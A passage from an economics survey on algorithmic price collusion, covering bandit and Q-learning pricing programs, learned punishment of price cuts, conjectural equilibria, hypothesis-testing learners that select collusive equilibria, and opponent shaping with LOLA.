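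A seller that sees only its own profits can still estimate such averages. The Exp3 algorithm does this by choosing prices with known probabilities and giving more weight to results from prices it was unlikely to choose. The extra weight compensates for the slow learning about unused prices that causes coupling.

With more than two prices, mean-based programs discard high prices step by step. In the running example, if neither firm can charge more than 1.67, no price above 1.08 is ever a best reply, so both programs eventually stop using those prices. The highest price still in use then follows the sequence of best replies down towards 0.77. The programs discard low prices in the same way, starting from the lowest. Bichler and colleagues prove that, in several standard markets, mean-based programs converge to the Nash price or one next to it on the price grid, even if demand is random or the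 sellers start at different times.

They also simulated four algorithms without this guarantee: UCB, epsilon-greedy, a version of Exp3 with constant exploration, and Thompson sampling, which picks prices according to how likely they are to be best. Each pair competed in five markets, with ten runs per market, and each run had 21 possible prices and lasted 250,000 periods. Only UCB against itself kept prices high, and its results varied greatly between runs. Pairs of different algorithms ended close to the Nash price.

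With more sellers the effect weakened, but markets with ten UCB sellers still had prices above the Nash level. In markets that combined UCB and Exp3, prices were high only if most of the ten sellers used UCB. Diversity of software therefore helps keep prices down, though sellers who buy from the same company may all use the same software. When one seller had the market to itself for the first 50,000 periods, it learned to charge a high price, and prices had not fully fallen to the competitive level by the end.

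In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) extend the guarantee to a wider class of programs. They call a price δ-dominated if some other price would have earned strictly more in all but a share δ of the periods so far. A program is domination-avoiding if, for any tolerance ε, there is a δ above zero such that in the long run it charges δ-dominated prices in at most a share ε of periods. This must hold however its rivals behave.

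A domination-avoiding program only has to avoid prices that have almost always been worse than another price, which is a weaker requirement than being mean-based. If two such programs compete under logit demand, their prices end up within two grid steps of the Nash price in almost all periods. A program that remembers past prices also meets the requirement if it runs a separate domination-avoiding learner for each remembered situation. Q-learning with past prices as a state does not meet it, because it may accept a lower profit now for a higher one later.

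Low external regret is not enough for this guarantee. External regret is how much more a program would have earned by charging the best single price against the same rival prices. Nisan and Zerah prove that two programs can charge arbitrarily high prices while their regret vanishes. In their example, customers must buy from one of two sellers, and the Nash price is 2. Suppose both sellers charge 10 in 100 out of every 101 periods and 1,000 in the remaining one. Each earns 9.90 on average, and neither could earn more by always charging the same price. A seller that always charged a little less than 10 would miss most of the profit from the rare high price and earn at most about 7.1. One that always charged 993 would sell almost nothing in the other periods and earn about 9.8.

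This trick does not work in the running example. If both firms vary their prices in unison, with mean m and variance v, each firm's regret per period is

(0.65 m - 0.5)² + 0.3 v

as long as both keep selling. It is zero only if both always charge 0.77. Bichler and colleagues likewise find only near-Nash outcomes when they compute the possible results of low regret for a market with linear demand. Nisan and Zerah's example needs customers who pay any price and programs that jump to 1,000 in the same periods. In their simulations, two standard low-regret algorithms converged to the Nash price. Even so, a regulator could not rely on low regret alone. Nisan and Zerah note that Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, found high prices in several cases where only one of the sellers minimises regret.

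### Is a table of values a conjecture?

A table of average profits gives an expected profit for every price, so it is a conjecture in Wellman and Hu's sense if the outcome is the firm's own profit. Two programs that have settled at a price of 1.67 are in a conjectural equilibrium if this price has the highest value in each program's table and that value matches the 0.83 each earns. The table's value for a price of 1.08 only has to be below 0.83.

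We can read each value in the table as a belief about the rival's price, namely the price that would produce that value. If two UCB programs have always moved their prices together, their value of 0.73 for 1.08 corresponds to a rival that also charges 1.08. They act as if they expected full matching, and every further joint trial confirms that expectation.

Translating a program's profit estimates into beliefs about its rival can also produce absurd beliefs. Suppose two programs explore for a single period, both happen to charge 1.67, and both commit to it because their tables still contain a zero for 1.08. A profit of zero at 1.08 would mean that the rival had cut its price to 0.12, but nothing in the program represents such a reaction. The programmer chose zero as the starting value, and a starting value of 2 would have made the program try 1.08. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in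 *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, argue that even among programs that remember past prices, high prices survive because the programs never try the profitable price cut.

Spontaneous coupling fits the definition less well because the programs' expectations keep turning out wrong. Each time they switch to 1.08, they expect to earn more than the 0.73 they soon get there. Their prices stay high on average because they repeatedly forget what they have learned.

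Two programs that both charge 1.08 and value a price of 1.67 at 0.15 are also in a conjectural equilibrium. Which outcome the programs reach depends on their starting values, exploration rules and whether their trials coincide, none of which is part of the definition. The definition does imply that the high prices would end if one program observed the result of charging 1.08 while its rival stayed at 1.67.

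## Learners with memory that punish price cuts

A firm that cuts its price to 1.08 may also lose profit because its rival observes the cut and charges less in the next period. The programs in the previous section could not respond this way because they never observed the rival's price. Two programs that remember last period's prices can learn to punish each other's price cuts.

### Q-learning with memory

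Q-learning with memory keeps a separate row of values for each situation, or state. The state is usually the pair of prices that the two firms charged in the previous period. A program that charges the price p in state s and earns a profit r updates a single entry of its table:

Q(s, p) ← Q(s, p) + α (r + δ max Q(s', ·) - Q(s, p))

Here s' is the new state, the two prices just charged, and max Q(s', ·) is the highest value in that state's row. As before, α is the learning rate and δ the weight on future profit. A price cut leads to a state in which one firm has undercut the other. If the rival tends to respond with a low price, the values in that state's row are low, which reduces the value of the cut.

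The learned policy lists the highest-valued price for every state. In the running example it might look like this:

- if both firms charged 1.67, charge 1.67;
- if both charged 0.5, charge 1.67;
- after any other pair of prices, charge 0.5.

Suppose both firms follow this policy, and firm 1 cuts its price to 1.08 once. It earns 1.17 instead of 0.83, but then both firms charge 0.5 for one period and earn 0.43 each before returning to a price of 1.67. With δ = 0.95, the two periods are worth 1.58 to firm 1, compared with 1.63 if it had not cut its price. Firm 1 also has a reason to charge 0.5 during the punishment, because any other price would prolong it. For δ of at least 0.83, the policy is a best reply to itself after every history, so it is a subgame perfect equilibrium for both firms to follow it.

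Learning such a policy is hard because each value sums profits far into the future. In this example, the table would show 16.67 for staying at 1.67 and 16.62 for cutting to 1.08. The program has to detect this 0.3% difference while its rival is also experimenting.

### Punishment after a forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues let two such programs compete under logit demand. Each unit cost 1 to produce, the Nash price was 1.47, and the price that maximized joint profit was about 1.92. The programs chose from 15 equally spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97, so each table had 225 states and 3,375 entries. The weight δ was 0.95. In period t, each program picked a random price with probability e^(-βt) and otherwise charged the price with the highest value.

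In the main example, α was 0.15 and β was 0.000004. The programs still picked random prices 67% of the time after 100,000 periods, and 2% of the time after a million. Calvano and colleagues considered learning complete once neither policy had changed for 100,000 periods. Learning took from about 400,000 to several million periods, depending on β. Across 10,000 combinations of α and β, the profit index ended between 0.7 and 0.9. In the main example it was 0.85, and prices were usually somewhat below the level that maximizes joint profit.

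The index fell to 0.16 when the learners were less patient (δ = 0.35), and it was also low when they had no memory. The price grid omits the exact Nash price, and this omission alone can raise the index to 0.12. Adding competitors reduced the index to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

To find out why firms did not undercut each other, Calvano and colleagues overrode one program's price for a single period after learning had ended, setting it to the best reply to the rival's price. Both programs then followed their learned policies. On average, the rival cut its price in the next period, and both prices then gradually returned to their old level, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lowered the deviating firm's discounted profit.

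When both firms had been charging 1.78 and one cut its price, the rival dropped to about 1.54 whatever the size of the cut, rather than matching it. The reaction slope was therefore about 6 after a cut of 0.04 and about 0.7 after a cut of 0.35 (to 1.43), so no single conjectured slope describes the rival. After small cuts, both firms' prices also fell below the price the researchers had imposed, which would be odd if the programs were merely drifting back to a resting point.

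### Firms that take turns

Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, studies two sellers of identical products whose pricing programs take turns changing prices. Each program sets its price based only on its rival's current price, so its policy is a reaction function. The old timing objection to conjectural variations doesn't apply here, because the rival has time to react and the program updates its table after observing the reaction.

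With seven possible prices from 0 to 1, 667 of 1,000 runs ended above the competitive benchmark, and each firm's policy was a best reply to the other's. In 241 of these, both firms charged 0.5, the price that maximizes joint profit. When Klein forced one firm to cut its price in those 241 runs, prices kept falling for a few periods before jumping back, and the cut lost that firm money overall.

With 25 prices, there were almost no equilibria. Instead, prices moved in cycles in which the firms undercut each other in small steps until one of them made a large increase. The same firm always made the increase, and the other firm benefited. Average profits stayed above the competitive level, but one firm could usually have done better against its rival's policy.

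Averages can hide such differences. Siegieda, in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, repeated Klein's simulation with seven prices and sorted the 1,000 runs by their final prices. The average price was about 0.42, which is not one of the seven prices.

| Outcome | Both firms remember one price | One firm remembers nothing | One firm remembers two prices |
|---|---|---|---|
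| Both charge 1/6 | – | 74% | – |
| Both charge 1/3 | 42% | 16% | 41% |
| Both charge 1/2 (joint-profit price) | 25% | 8% | 51% |
| Both charge 2/3 | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Price cycles | 30% | – | 5% |

Siegieda concludes that unequal memory stabilises collusion. This is plausible when one firm remembers more than usual, but not when one remembers nothing. Siegieda calls the price of 1/6 slightly above the competitive level, but it is a Nash price if the firms set prices only once, because the only lower price on the grid is zero. In the remaining quarter of those runs, the firm with memory could earn more by undercutting the other. If both charge 1/2, for instance, it could raise its profit from 0.125 to 0.222 by charging 1/3, at least until the other program relearned its price.

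### Demand that changes

If high prices depend on punishment, they should be hardest to maintain when undercutting is most tempting. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) tests this in a market where the cheaper seller serves all customers. Demand is randomly high or low, and both pricing programs have this information before they set prices. Undercutting gains more customers when demand is high, but the future profit at stake is the same in both cases. For this reason, Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) predicted that moderately patient firms would charge less when demand is high.

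Ye's programs most often did so when δ was between about 0.70 and 0.85, although in theory this requires δ to be below 0.58. At δ = 0.96, the most common outcome was a single price for both levels of demand, averaging 2.66, whereas theory predicts the prices that maximize joint profit, 3 and 5. When Ye forced one of these programs to undercut by the smallest possible step, the cut was profitable in 17% of cases if demand was low and in 31% if it was high. The programs thus respond to the gain from undercutting roughly as theory predicts, but they need a higher δ and deter undercutting less reliably. According to Ye, Ballestero found in 2021 that random costs do not seem to prevent collusion either when firms take turns.

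### Tested reactions and untested conjectures

A pair of learned policies that punish price cuts can be a conjectural equilibrium in Wellman and Hu's sense, since each program correctly predicts the profit from the price it charges. But each program's estimates for the price cuts it does not make are also based on experience. In the main example of Calvano and colleagues, random exploration alone updated each table entry about 20 times, and the rival's actual responses affected those updates.

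Calvano and colleagues also calculated the best reply to each rival's final policy. In half of the sessions, neither firm could have gained by switching to it, and on average a firm gave up only 0.2% of its discounted profit by not switching. Hahn's worker, by contrast, gave up 160 euros a week. In the running example, a firm that wrongly expects its rival to match any price cut misses a gain of 41% for at least one period. Hahn's equilibrium lasts because nobody tests the belief that supports it, whereas most of the pricing programs would lose money if they tested theirs again.

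The two cases also differ in whether they require patience. A belief that rivals match prices instantly can sustain high prices even if firms ignore future profits. Learned punishments come a period later, so they deter only programs that give weight to future profits, and high profits largely disappear when the discount factor δ is low. With these punishments, each firm correctly expects a reaction that its rival would carry out, as in an equilibrium of a repeated game.

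The learned policies do not match the theory exactly. They are very rarely subgame perfect, because the programs seldom reach most of the 225 states and learn less about them. Some punishments would therefore cost the punishing firm more than necessary.

Beliefs that the programs have tested can also become outdated. After exploration has faded, a program no longer tries price cuts, so it stops updating its estimates of their value. Suppose firm 2's owner then installs software that ignores price cuts but happens to charge the same price as before. Firm 1 would still expect a price cut to be punished, and nothing it observed would contradict this, so its once-correct belief would now be a conjecture of Hahn's kind.

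### Does learning take too long?

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, argue that these simulations give competition authorities no reason for alarm. With δ = 0.95, a firm earns less than 0.1% of its total discounted profit after the first 165 periods, yet learning takes hundreds of thousands of periods. In those 165 periods, the programs choose almost all their prices at random. They still earn more than the Nash profit, but only because most prices on the grid are above the Nash price. On a grid centred on the Nash price, random pricing would earn them 22% less than the Nash profit.

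The figure of 165 periods depends on δ. Den Boer and colleagues note that for a firm that changes its price daily, an interest rate of 3.7% a year corresponds to a δ of 0.9999, which extends the relevant period to about 84,500 days. Q-learning works poorly when δ is that close to 1, but an owner could set the program's δ to 0.95 and still care about profits years from now. The long learning time is a harder objection to answer. Learning typically takes about 850,000 periods in these simulations, which is about 19 months at one price a minute and more than 2,300 years at one price a day.

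Calvano and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They point out that profits begin to rise long before learning is complete, and that firms could train their programs in simulations first. To test the second idea, they paired programs that had each trained with a different partner. The profit index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.2, but recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Den Boer and colleagues reply that a firm cannot simulate customers whose demand it does not know. The drop in profits also indicates that what a program learns about punishment applies mainly to the rival it trained with.

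Den Boer and colleagues also question the forced price cut as evidence. Suppose firm 2 punishes firm 1's price cuts for one period, but firm 1 ignores cuts by firm 2. Forcing firm 1 to cut its price would produce a price war and a return to high prices, as in the simulations. But firm 2 could undercut firm 1 without being punished, so the high prices are not an equilibrium. This objection is valid against a test on only one firm, and forcing each firm in turn to cut its price would expose the problem. The objection is weaker against Calvano and colleagues' calculation of best replies, which covers both firms.

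### Would a rival use the same program?

In the main simulations, both firms use Q-learning with the same settings and start at the same time. The later published version of *Artificial Collusion* argues that such synchronisation "suggests the need for an explicit cartel agreement".

Den Boer and colleagues let Q-learning compete with Exp3, the bandit algorithm from the previous section. With δ = 0.9999, the discounted profits of the firm in each row, rescaled like the profit index, were:

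| Firm's algorithm | Rival uses Exp3 | Rival uses Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Q-learning | 0.26 | 0.49 |

The choice of algorithm is itself a prisoner's dilemma. A firm earns more with Exp3 whichever algorithm its rival uses, but both firms would earn more if both used Q-learning than if both used Exp3. The high price grid inflates all four numbers, so the differences between them matter more than their levels.

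Newer algorithms that use deep reinforcement learning learn faster because they replace the table with a neural network, so each experience also changes the estimates for similar situations. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested two common versions. Deep Q-networks (DQN) learn from a store of past experiences, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses recent experiences to adjust the pricing policy directly. In a logit market, the profit index was about 0.1 for two DQN programs and close to 0 for two PPO programs, compared with 0.6 for two Q-learners with tables.

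Deng and colleagues also let the deep learners compete with a Q-learner whose table was fixed. The Q-learner kept charging about 1.8, while the deep learners moved to about 1.6 and usually earned more than they would have at the joint-profit price. This is surprising because Calvano and colleagues found almost nothing to gain from exploiting a trained Q-learner. One possible explanation is that Deng and colleagues stopped training their Q-learners after a million periods because prices and profits looked stable by then, although the programs may not yet have learned to punish price cuts reliably.

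Deep learning does not always lead to competitive prices, however. Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2025), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, model airlines that sell a fixed number of seats before departure. Both DQN and PPO learned to collude over many repetitions of the sales period, and Friedrich and colleagues report that they punished deviations. In theory, punishment cannot sustain collusion in this market. Nobody can punish a price cut in the last round of sales, so firms compete in that round whatever happened before. A price cut in the round before it therefore goes unpunished too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. The programs react to real threats from their rivals, but those threats are not part of an equilibrium. The results for deep learners so far depend on the market and the training, so they neither confirm nor remove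 the concern about Q-learning.

### When punishment can be learned

To find out when punishment can be part of an equilibrium, den Boer and colleagues reduce the problem to two prices. They assume that both programs remember one period and pick a random price with a fixed probability ε. Only three policies can then be best replies to themselves:

- always charge the low price;
- grim trigger, which charges the high price only if both firms did so in the previous period;
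- win-stay-lose-shift, which charges the high price if both firms charged the same price in the previous period, and otherwise the low one.

The first is always an equilibrium. The other two are equilibria only if the firms are patient enough and don't explore too much. With the previous section's prices of 1.67 and 1.08, grim trigger requires a δ of at least 0.77 when there is no exploration. If δ = 0.95, it also requires ε to be below about 11%. Win-stay-lose-shift can't be an equilibrium with these prices at any δ, because undercutting gains a firm 0.34 and one period at 1.08 costs it only 0.10. It would need a harsher punishment, such as the price of 0.5 in the policy described earlier.

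Undercutting is less tempting in Calvano and colleagues' market. With only the Nash price and the joint-profit price available and δ = 0.95, grim trigger is an equilibrium when ε is below 52%, and win-stay-lose-shift is one when ε is below 29%. Exploration matters because a rival that mostly picks prices at random cannot punish reliably. Den Boer and colleagues prove that for every δ in this market, there is a level of exploration above which the only equilibrium is to charge the same price whatever happened before. This also holds with more than two prices.

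Even when an equilibrium with punishment exists, the programs may not find it. Both first learn to charge the low price, and they discover the benefit of the high one only if they try it at the same time. If they explore independently at rate ε, they both try the high price with probability ε²/4 per period, or about 2% when ε is 29%. Exploration has to fall far enough for punishment to work, but slowly enough for the programs to keep trying the high price together.

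In den Boer and colleagues' simulations, ε fell below 29% after about 12,300 periods, and a little under half of the runs reached one of the two punishing equilibria. Nearly all of these runs ended in win-stay-lose-shift. Grim trigger rarely survives exploration, because one random price cut sends both firms to the low price until they happen to raise their prices in the same period. The share of runs that reached a punishing equilibrium was 1% when exploration faded a hundred times faster and 55% when it faded a hundred times more slowly. Longer exploration thus makes punishment more likely, whereas it makes high prices less likely for explore-then-commit programs without memory.

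These results concern which equilibria exist and how often simulations reach them, and they do not guarantee that learning will converge. *Can Decentralized Q-learning learn to collude?* (2024) points out that no algorithm known to collude had such a guarantee, and summarises methods for calculating how likely collusion is with an algorithm that provably converges. Convergence is hard to guarantee for ordinary Q-learning because each program's policy changes while its rival is still measuring the response to it. If programs kept their policies fixed for long stretches, each would have time to measure those responses accurately.

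## Belief testing and the selection of collusive equilibria

Measuring a rival's policy also lets a firm check its beliefs about that policy. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (Foster and Young, 2003) bases a theory of learning on such checks. Each player holds a hypothesis about its opponents' strategies for the whole repeated game, including how they respond to past play, and plays a nearly best reply to it. Players frequently test their hypotheses against their opponents' recent actions and replace those that fail.

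Young (2007), in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, describes a simple version for two players, in which the hypothesis is just a fixed probability for each of the opponent's actions:

1. Pick a hypothesis at random.
2. Play a smoothed best response to it, which mostly chooses the best action but gives every action some probability.
3. In each period, start a test with probability 1/s.
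4. During a test, record the opponent's actions for s periods. If their frequencies differ from the hypothesis by more than a tolerance τ, go back to step 1. Otherwise keep the hypothesis.

If s is large and τ is small, the players are close to an equilibrium in almost all periods, even though neither knows the other's payoffs. Foster and Young earlier proved that perfectly rational players may never learn to predict each other if they are uncertain enough about each other's payoffs. Hypothesis testing avoids this problem because the players optimise only approximately. It also relies on random search, in which the players keep rejecting wrong hypotheses until they happen to draw ones that fit.

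In a repeated pricing game, however, many pairs of hypotheses can be correct. Two firms can correctly expect each other to charge 0.77 forever, or to charge 1.67 and punish price cuts. Norman (2006) points out in *Learning to Forgive* that hypothesis testers never settle on one equilibrium. They spend most of their time in equilibria that are easy to enter and hard to leave, and how they revise their beliefs determines which equilibria those are.

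### An algorithm that explores less when profits are high

Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, link these revisions to profit. Their algorithm divides time into long epochs, and each firm goes through four steps per epoch:

1. **Play.** The firm holds a belief about its rivals' policies, which gives the probability of each of their actions after every history it can remember. It plays a smoothed best response to this belief throughout the epoch.
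2. **Test.** With a fixed probability, the firm tests whether its belief is within τ of its rivals' actual policies after every history. It compares how well policies close to its belief explain the data with how well the best-fitting policy does.
3. **Revise.** If the belief fails, the firm draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the firm usually keeps it, but still draws a new one with probability ξ^f(V).
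4. **Respond.** The firm calculates its smoothed best response to the belief it now holds.

V is the discounted profit the firm expects under its belief, f is a positive function that increases with V, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1. A firm that expects a high profit is therefore less likely to explore, which here means trying a new belief instead of a new price.

### The worst-off firm

Suppose that f(V) is the average profit per period, and consider two equilibria of the running example. In the first, both firms charge the Nash price of 0.77, whatever happened before. In the second, firm 1 charges 1.50 and firm 2 charges 1.20. If either departs from this plan, both charge zero for one period and then return to it. Neither firm gains by departing if δ is at least 0.66. With ξ at one in a million, the chance that a firm replaces a belief that has passed its test is:

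| Equilibrium | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit | Firm 1 explores | Firm 2 explores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 3,500 |
| Firm 1 charges 1.50, firm 2 charges 1.20 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 1.3 million |

The unequal equilibrium has the higher total profit, but it breaks down about 1.5 times as often as the other, almost always because of firm 1. The ratio rises to 4.8 when ξ is 10^-12 and to 46 when ξ is 10^-24. As ξ approaches zero, only the worst-off firm's profit matters for which equilibrium is selected.

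The firms' next equilibrium does not have to resemble the last. When firm 1 adopts a new belief, it also changes its policy, which can make firm 2's belief fail. Wang and Wu assume that a firm can always draw a belief that causes every firm's next test to fail. All firms then search at random and may reach any equilibrium. Since one exploration can move the firms from any equilibrium to any other, selection when ξ is small depends on how hard each equilibrium is to leave.

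A state is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time spent in it does not approach zero as exploration and testing errors become very rare. Wang and Wu prove in their first theorem that, under their conditions, a state is stochastically stable exactly when every firm's belief is within τ of the truth and the lowest f(V) among the firms is as high as such beliefs allow. With suitable learning parameters, each of these states is an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

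Of the two equilibria in the table, learning therefore favours the one at the Nash price. But if the firms can also sustain a price of 1.67 by punishing price cuts, learning favours that equilibrium over both. At that price, each firm earns 0.83 and explores with a probability of 1 in 100,000, so the equilibrium breaks down 28 times less often than the one at the Nash price.

### Longer memory and quantity competition

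In a repeated game, Wang and Wu let firms remember public signals, such as prices or quantities, from the last L periods. They prove in their second theorem that a larger L never lowers the selected minimum value if the learning parameters stay the same. A firm with a longer memory can ignore the oldest signals, so every equilibrium that was possible with a shorter memory is still possible.

But more memory does not always raise the value. In the market where firms can charge only 1.67 or 1.08, firms without memory earn 0.73 in equilibrium. If they remember one period and δ is at least 0.77, grim trigger lets them earn 0.83. Remembering a second period does not raise the value further, because no pair of policies gives both firms more than 0.83. The theorem concerns the profits that firms expect, so actual profits may fall slightly when beliefs are not exactly right.

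Wang and Wu's third theorem applies to firms that sell identical products and repeatedly choose quantities. Each firm observes all outputs with random error, and some combination of outputs gives every firm more than its Nash profit. If the firms are patient enough, remember enough periods and observe outputs accurately enough, there are learning parameters for which every stochastically stable state is collusive. If the firms are also identical and can maximise joint profit by producing equal amounts, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level.

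To prove this, Wang and Wu construct one collusive equilibrium, in which firms restrict output until a signal reveals a deviation, then produce the Nash quantities for a fixed number of periods. Learning selects the outcome with the highest minimum profit across firms, so the worst-off firm in that outcome cannot earn much less than the worst-off firm in the constructed equilibrium.

Collusion can require only modest patience and memory. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 1 minus their combined output. Each earns 0.125 if they share the monopoly output and 0.111 at the Nash quantities, and a firm that deviates from its share of the monopoly output earns at most 0.141. If the firms observe outputs without error, two periods of punishment at the Nash quantities deter deviation for δ above about 0.67, so the firms only need to remember two periods.

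When firms differ, the theorem's definition of "collusive" is weak. It requires only that the lowest profit among the firms exceed the lowest Nash profit among them. If two firms would earn 1 and 3 at the Nash quantities, an outcome where each earns 1.5 counts as collusive, even though total profit is lower. The result for identical firms is therefore much stronger evidence of high prices.

### How much depends on the exploration rule

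If firms explored with the same small probability regardless of their profits, all equilibria would be about equally hard to leave. By the logic of Wang and Wu's proof, all the equilibria would then be stochastically stable, including the one in which both firms always charge the Nash price.

This is an instance of a general problem. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, show that random changes favour particular outcomes only because of how their probability varies between states. Suitably chosen small probabilities can support any long-run pattern that is possible without random changes. *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities* explains that in a game with two actions per player and two strict equilibria, either equilibrium can be selected.

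*Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (Yang and Wu, 2025) studies an earlier version of the algorithm for games without memory. One of its examples is a stag hunt, in which two players earn 4 each if both hunt stag, hunting hare always earns 3, and hunting stag alone earns nothing. This version selects stag, because both earn more that way. The best-known models of random mistakes favour the risk-dominant equilibrium, which here is hare, because hunting stag does at least as well as hunting hare only if the other player hunts stag with a probability of at least three quarters.

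Both firms also need to use the same rule. In another of Yang and Wu's examples, two players earn 2 and 1 if they both go to the opera, 1 and 2 if they both go to football, and nothing if they go to different places. When they share a rule, both meeting places are stochastically stable. If player 2 subtracts 0.1 from its payoff when deciding whether to explore, it becomes harder to satisfy, and only football is stochastically stable, which benefits player 2.

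A firm could exploit this by choosing software that explores more readily. If firm 2 is always more likely to explore than firm 1, learning selects the equilibrium that is best for firm 2. In the running example, firm 2 would prefer the unequal equilibrium to sharing the joint-profit price. It would earn 1.02 there, while firm 1 would earn less than at the Nash price. If both firms tried this, exploration might become too frequent for the theorem to be a useful guide.

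Jindani (2024), in *Learning efficient equilibria in repeated games*, describes a similar algorithm for two players, in which exploration depends on the average payoff during the test. If players judge their payoffs in absolute terms, the algorithm again favours the outcome with the highest minimum payoff. If each player instead judges its payoff relative to the most it could get in any outcome acceptable to both, the player with the higher maximum gets more. In Jindani's asymmetric prisoner's dilemma, this changes the payoffs from 2 each to 2.4 and 1.6.

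High profits can arise without exploration that depends on payoffs. Norman obtains efficient equilibria by assuming that players who reject a hypothesis usually adopt a very similar one. Random mistakes eventually lead players with unforgiving strategies into the worst possible punishment. They then have nothing to lose by trying to cooperate, and small changes in belief can gradually restore high payoffs. When strategies forgive mistakes, such changes rarely disrupt cooperation. This result makes the selection of collusive prices more plausible, but it relies on a different assumption about how firms revise beliefs.

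### Beliefs that are right after every history

Hahn's worker only has to be right about what happens at the current wage, whereas Wang and Wu's firms have to be nearly right about what their rivals would do after every remembered history, including after price cuts that hardly ever occur. If a firm wrongly believes that its rival would match a price cut in the next period, a sufficiently long test will reveal the error. The selected high prices are therefore sustained by punishments that rivals would actually carry out. Learning adds to the theory of repeated games a reason why firms would reach one equilibrium and not another.

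The theorem requires firms to have very accurate beliefs. In the market with prices of 1.67 and 1.08, one period of memory and δ = 0.95, Wang and Wu's bounds ensure that no firm can gain more than 1% of its discounted profit by changing its policy only if each firm knows the probability of each rival price after every history to within about 0.0001.

The price cuts needed to test such a belief come only from the randomness in the firms' smoothed best responses, and the same bounds limit that randomness. If both firms use grim trigger and observe prices without error, they would cut prices less than once in 10^115 periods, and an epoch would have to be longer than that. The bounds are sufficient but not necessary, so firms could probably test the belief with noisier choices and much shorter epochs. Observation errors would also help, because a misread price triggers the punishment too. But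 playing almost optimally still makes it hard for firms to collect enough data on what happens when they deviate.

Testing errors must also be much rarer than exploration. With ξ at one in a trillion, a firm that earns 0.83 explores once in 10 billion tests. If it rejected a correct belief once in a million tests, errors would end the high-price equilibrium far more often than exploration would. Errors would also end low-price equilibria at a similar rate, so high profits would no longer keep an equilibrium from ending.

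Wang and Wu acknowledge that their algorithm requires knowledge of the market as well as coordinated epochs and restarts. The restarts let firms collect data on the first few periods of the game, before their memories are full. A shared calendar might coordinate the epochs, but competing firms would have little reason to reset their memories at the same time unless they had agreed to. The algorithm is therefore a poor model of firms that adopt pricing software separately.

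### How long selection takes

The theorem describes how firms divide their time in the very long run, but not when they first reach a collusive equilibrium. In the example with ξ = 10^-24, the unequal equilibrium breaks down 46 times as often as the one at the Nash price. It still lasts about 1.7 trillion epochs on average, even if both firms test in almost every epoch, so firms that started there would be very unlikely to leave it in any realistic amount of time.

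A different f can speed this up. Suppose f stays close to zero up to a profit of 0.5 and then rises as fast as profit does. The ratio between the two breakdown rates is still 46, but the unequal equilibrium now lasts about two epochs and the Nash one about 80. If the search between equilibria takes thousands of epochs, however, the firms spend almost all their time with beliefs that fail their tests.

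The search could take far longer than that. With 15 prices and one period of memory, as in Calvano and colleagues' simulations, there are 225 possible histories and more than 10^264 policies that choose a definite price after each one. Drawing beliefs from this set with equal probability would be hopeless. Under the theorem, firms can favour some beliefs over others, provided that every belief has some chance of being drawn. Jindani suggests giving most of the weight to beliefs that fit the rival's recent actions, which should shorten the search, but the theorem doesn't establish by how much. Each additional period of memory makes the problem worse, since remembering two periods raises the number of histories to 50,625.

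## Agents that model their rivals: opponent shaping and language models

With opponent shaping, a firm that knows how its rival learns can calculate the rival's next step and set its own price to influence that step, instead of searching for beliefs at random.

### Predicting the rival's next step

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the best-known version, LOLA for short. They compare it with a naive learner, which moves in whatever direction raises its own payoff and treats its opponent as fixed. In the two-firm example, a naive firm 2 changes its price in each step by

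Δp_2 = η (1 - 2p_2 + 0.7 p_1)

The expression in brackets is the rate at which firm 2's profit changes with its own price, and η is the step size. A LOLA firm 1 tries to raise the profit it will earn after firm 2 has taken this step. If V_1 is firm 1's profit and δ its own step size, it changes its price by

δ × (∂V_1/∂p_1 + ∂V_1/∂p_2 × ∂Δp_2/∂p_1)

The first term is the naive update. The second is firm 1's gain from influencing firm 2. It multiplies the value to firm 1 of a higher p_2 by the amount that firm 2's step grows when p_1 rises.

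That last factor is a conjectured slope. Chasnov, Fiez and Ratliff, in *Opponent Anticipation via Conjectural Variations*, show that LOLA and several related algorithms differ mainly in what each player conjectures about the other's next move. In the example the slope is ν = 0.7η. If η is 0.5, the predicted step takes firm 2 exactly to its best reply, so ν is 0.35 and prices settle as follows:

| Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
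|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| LOLA | Naive | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| LOLA | LOLA | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

An agent gets a higher payoff by switching to LOLA, whichever method its rival uses. Foerster and colleagues found the same incentive in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where each agent learns how likely it should be to cooperate after each possible outcome of the previous round. Naive learners ended up defecting, while LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. The first version of LOLA had access to the opponent's internal parameters, and a later one inferred them from behaviour. LOLA's update also needs the opponent's payoffs.

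### When both firms assume the other is naive

The result in the last row of the table depends on each LOLA firm wrongly assuming that its rival is a naive learner. At a price of 0.95, each firm predicts that its rival is about to cut to 0.83. The rival stays at 0.95, but both firms repeat the wrong prediction at every step because LOLA never compares its predictions with what happens. Prices have settled, but this is not a conjectural equilibrium, because the firms expected a different outcome.

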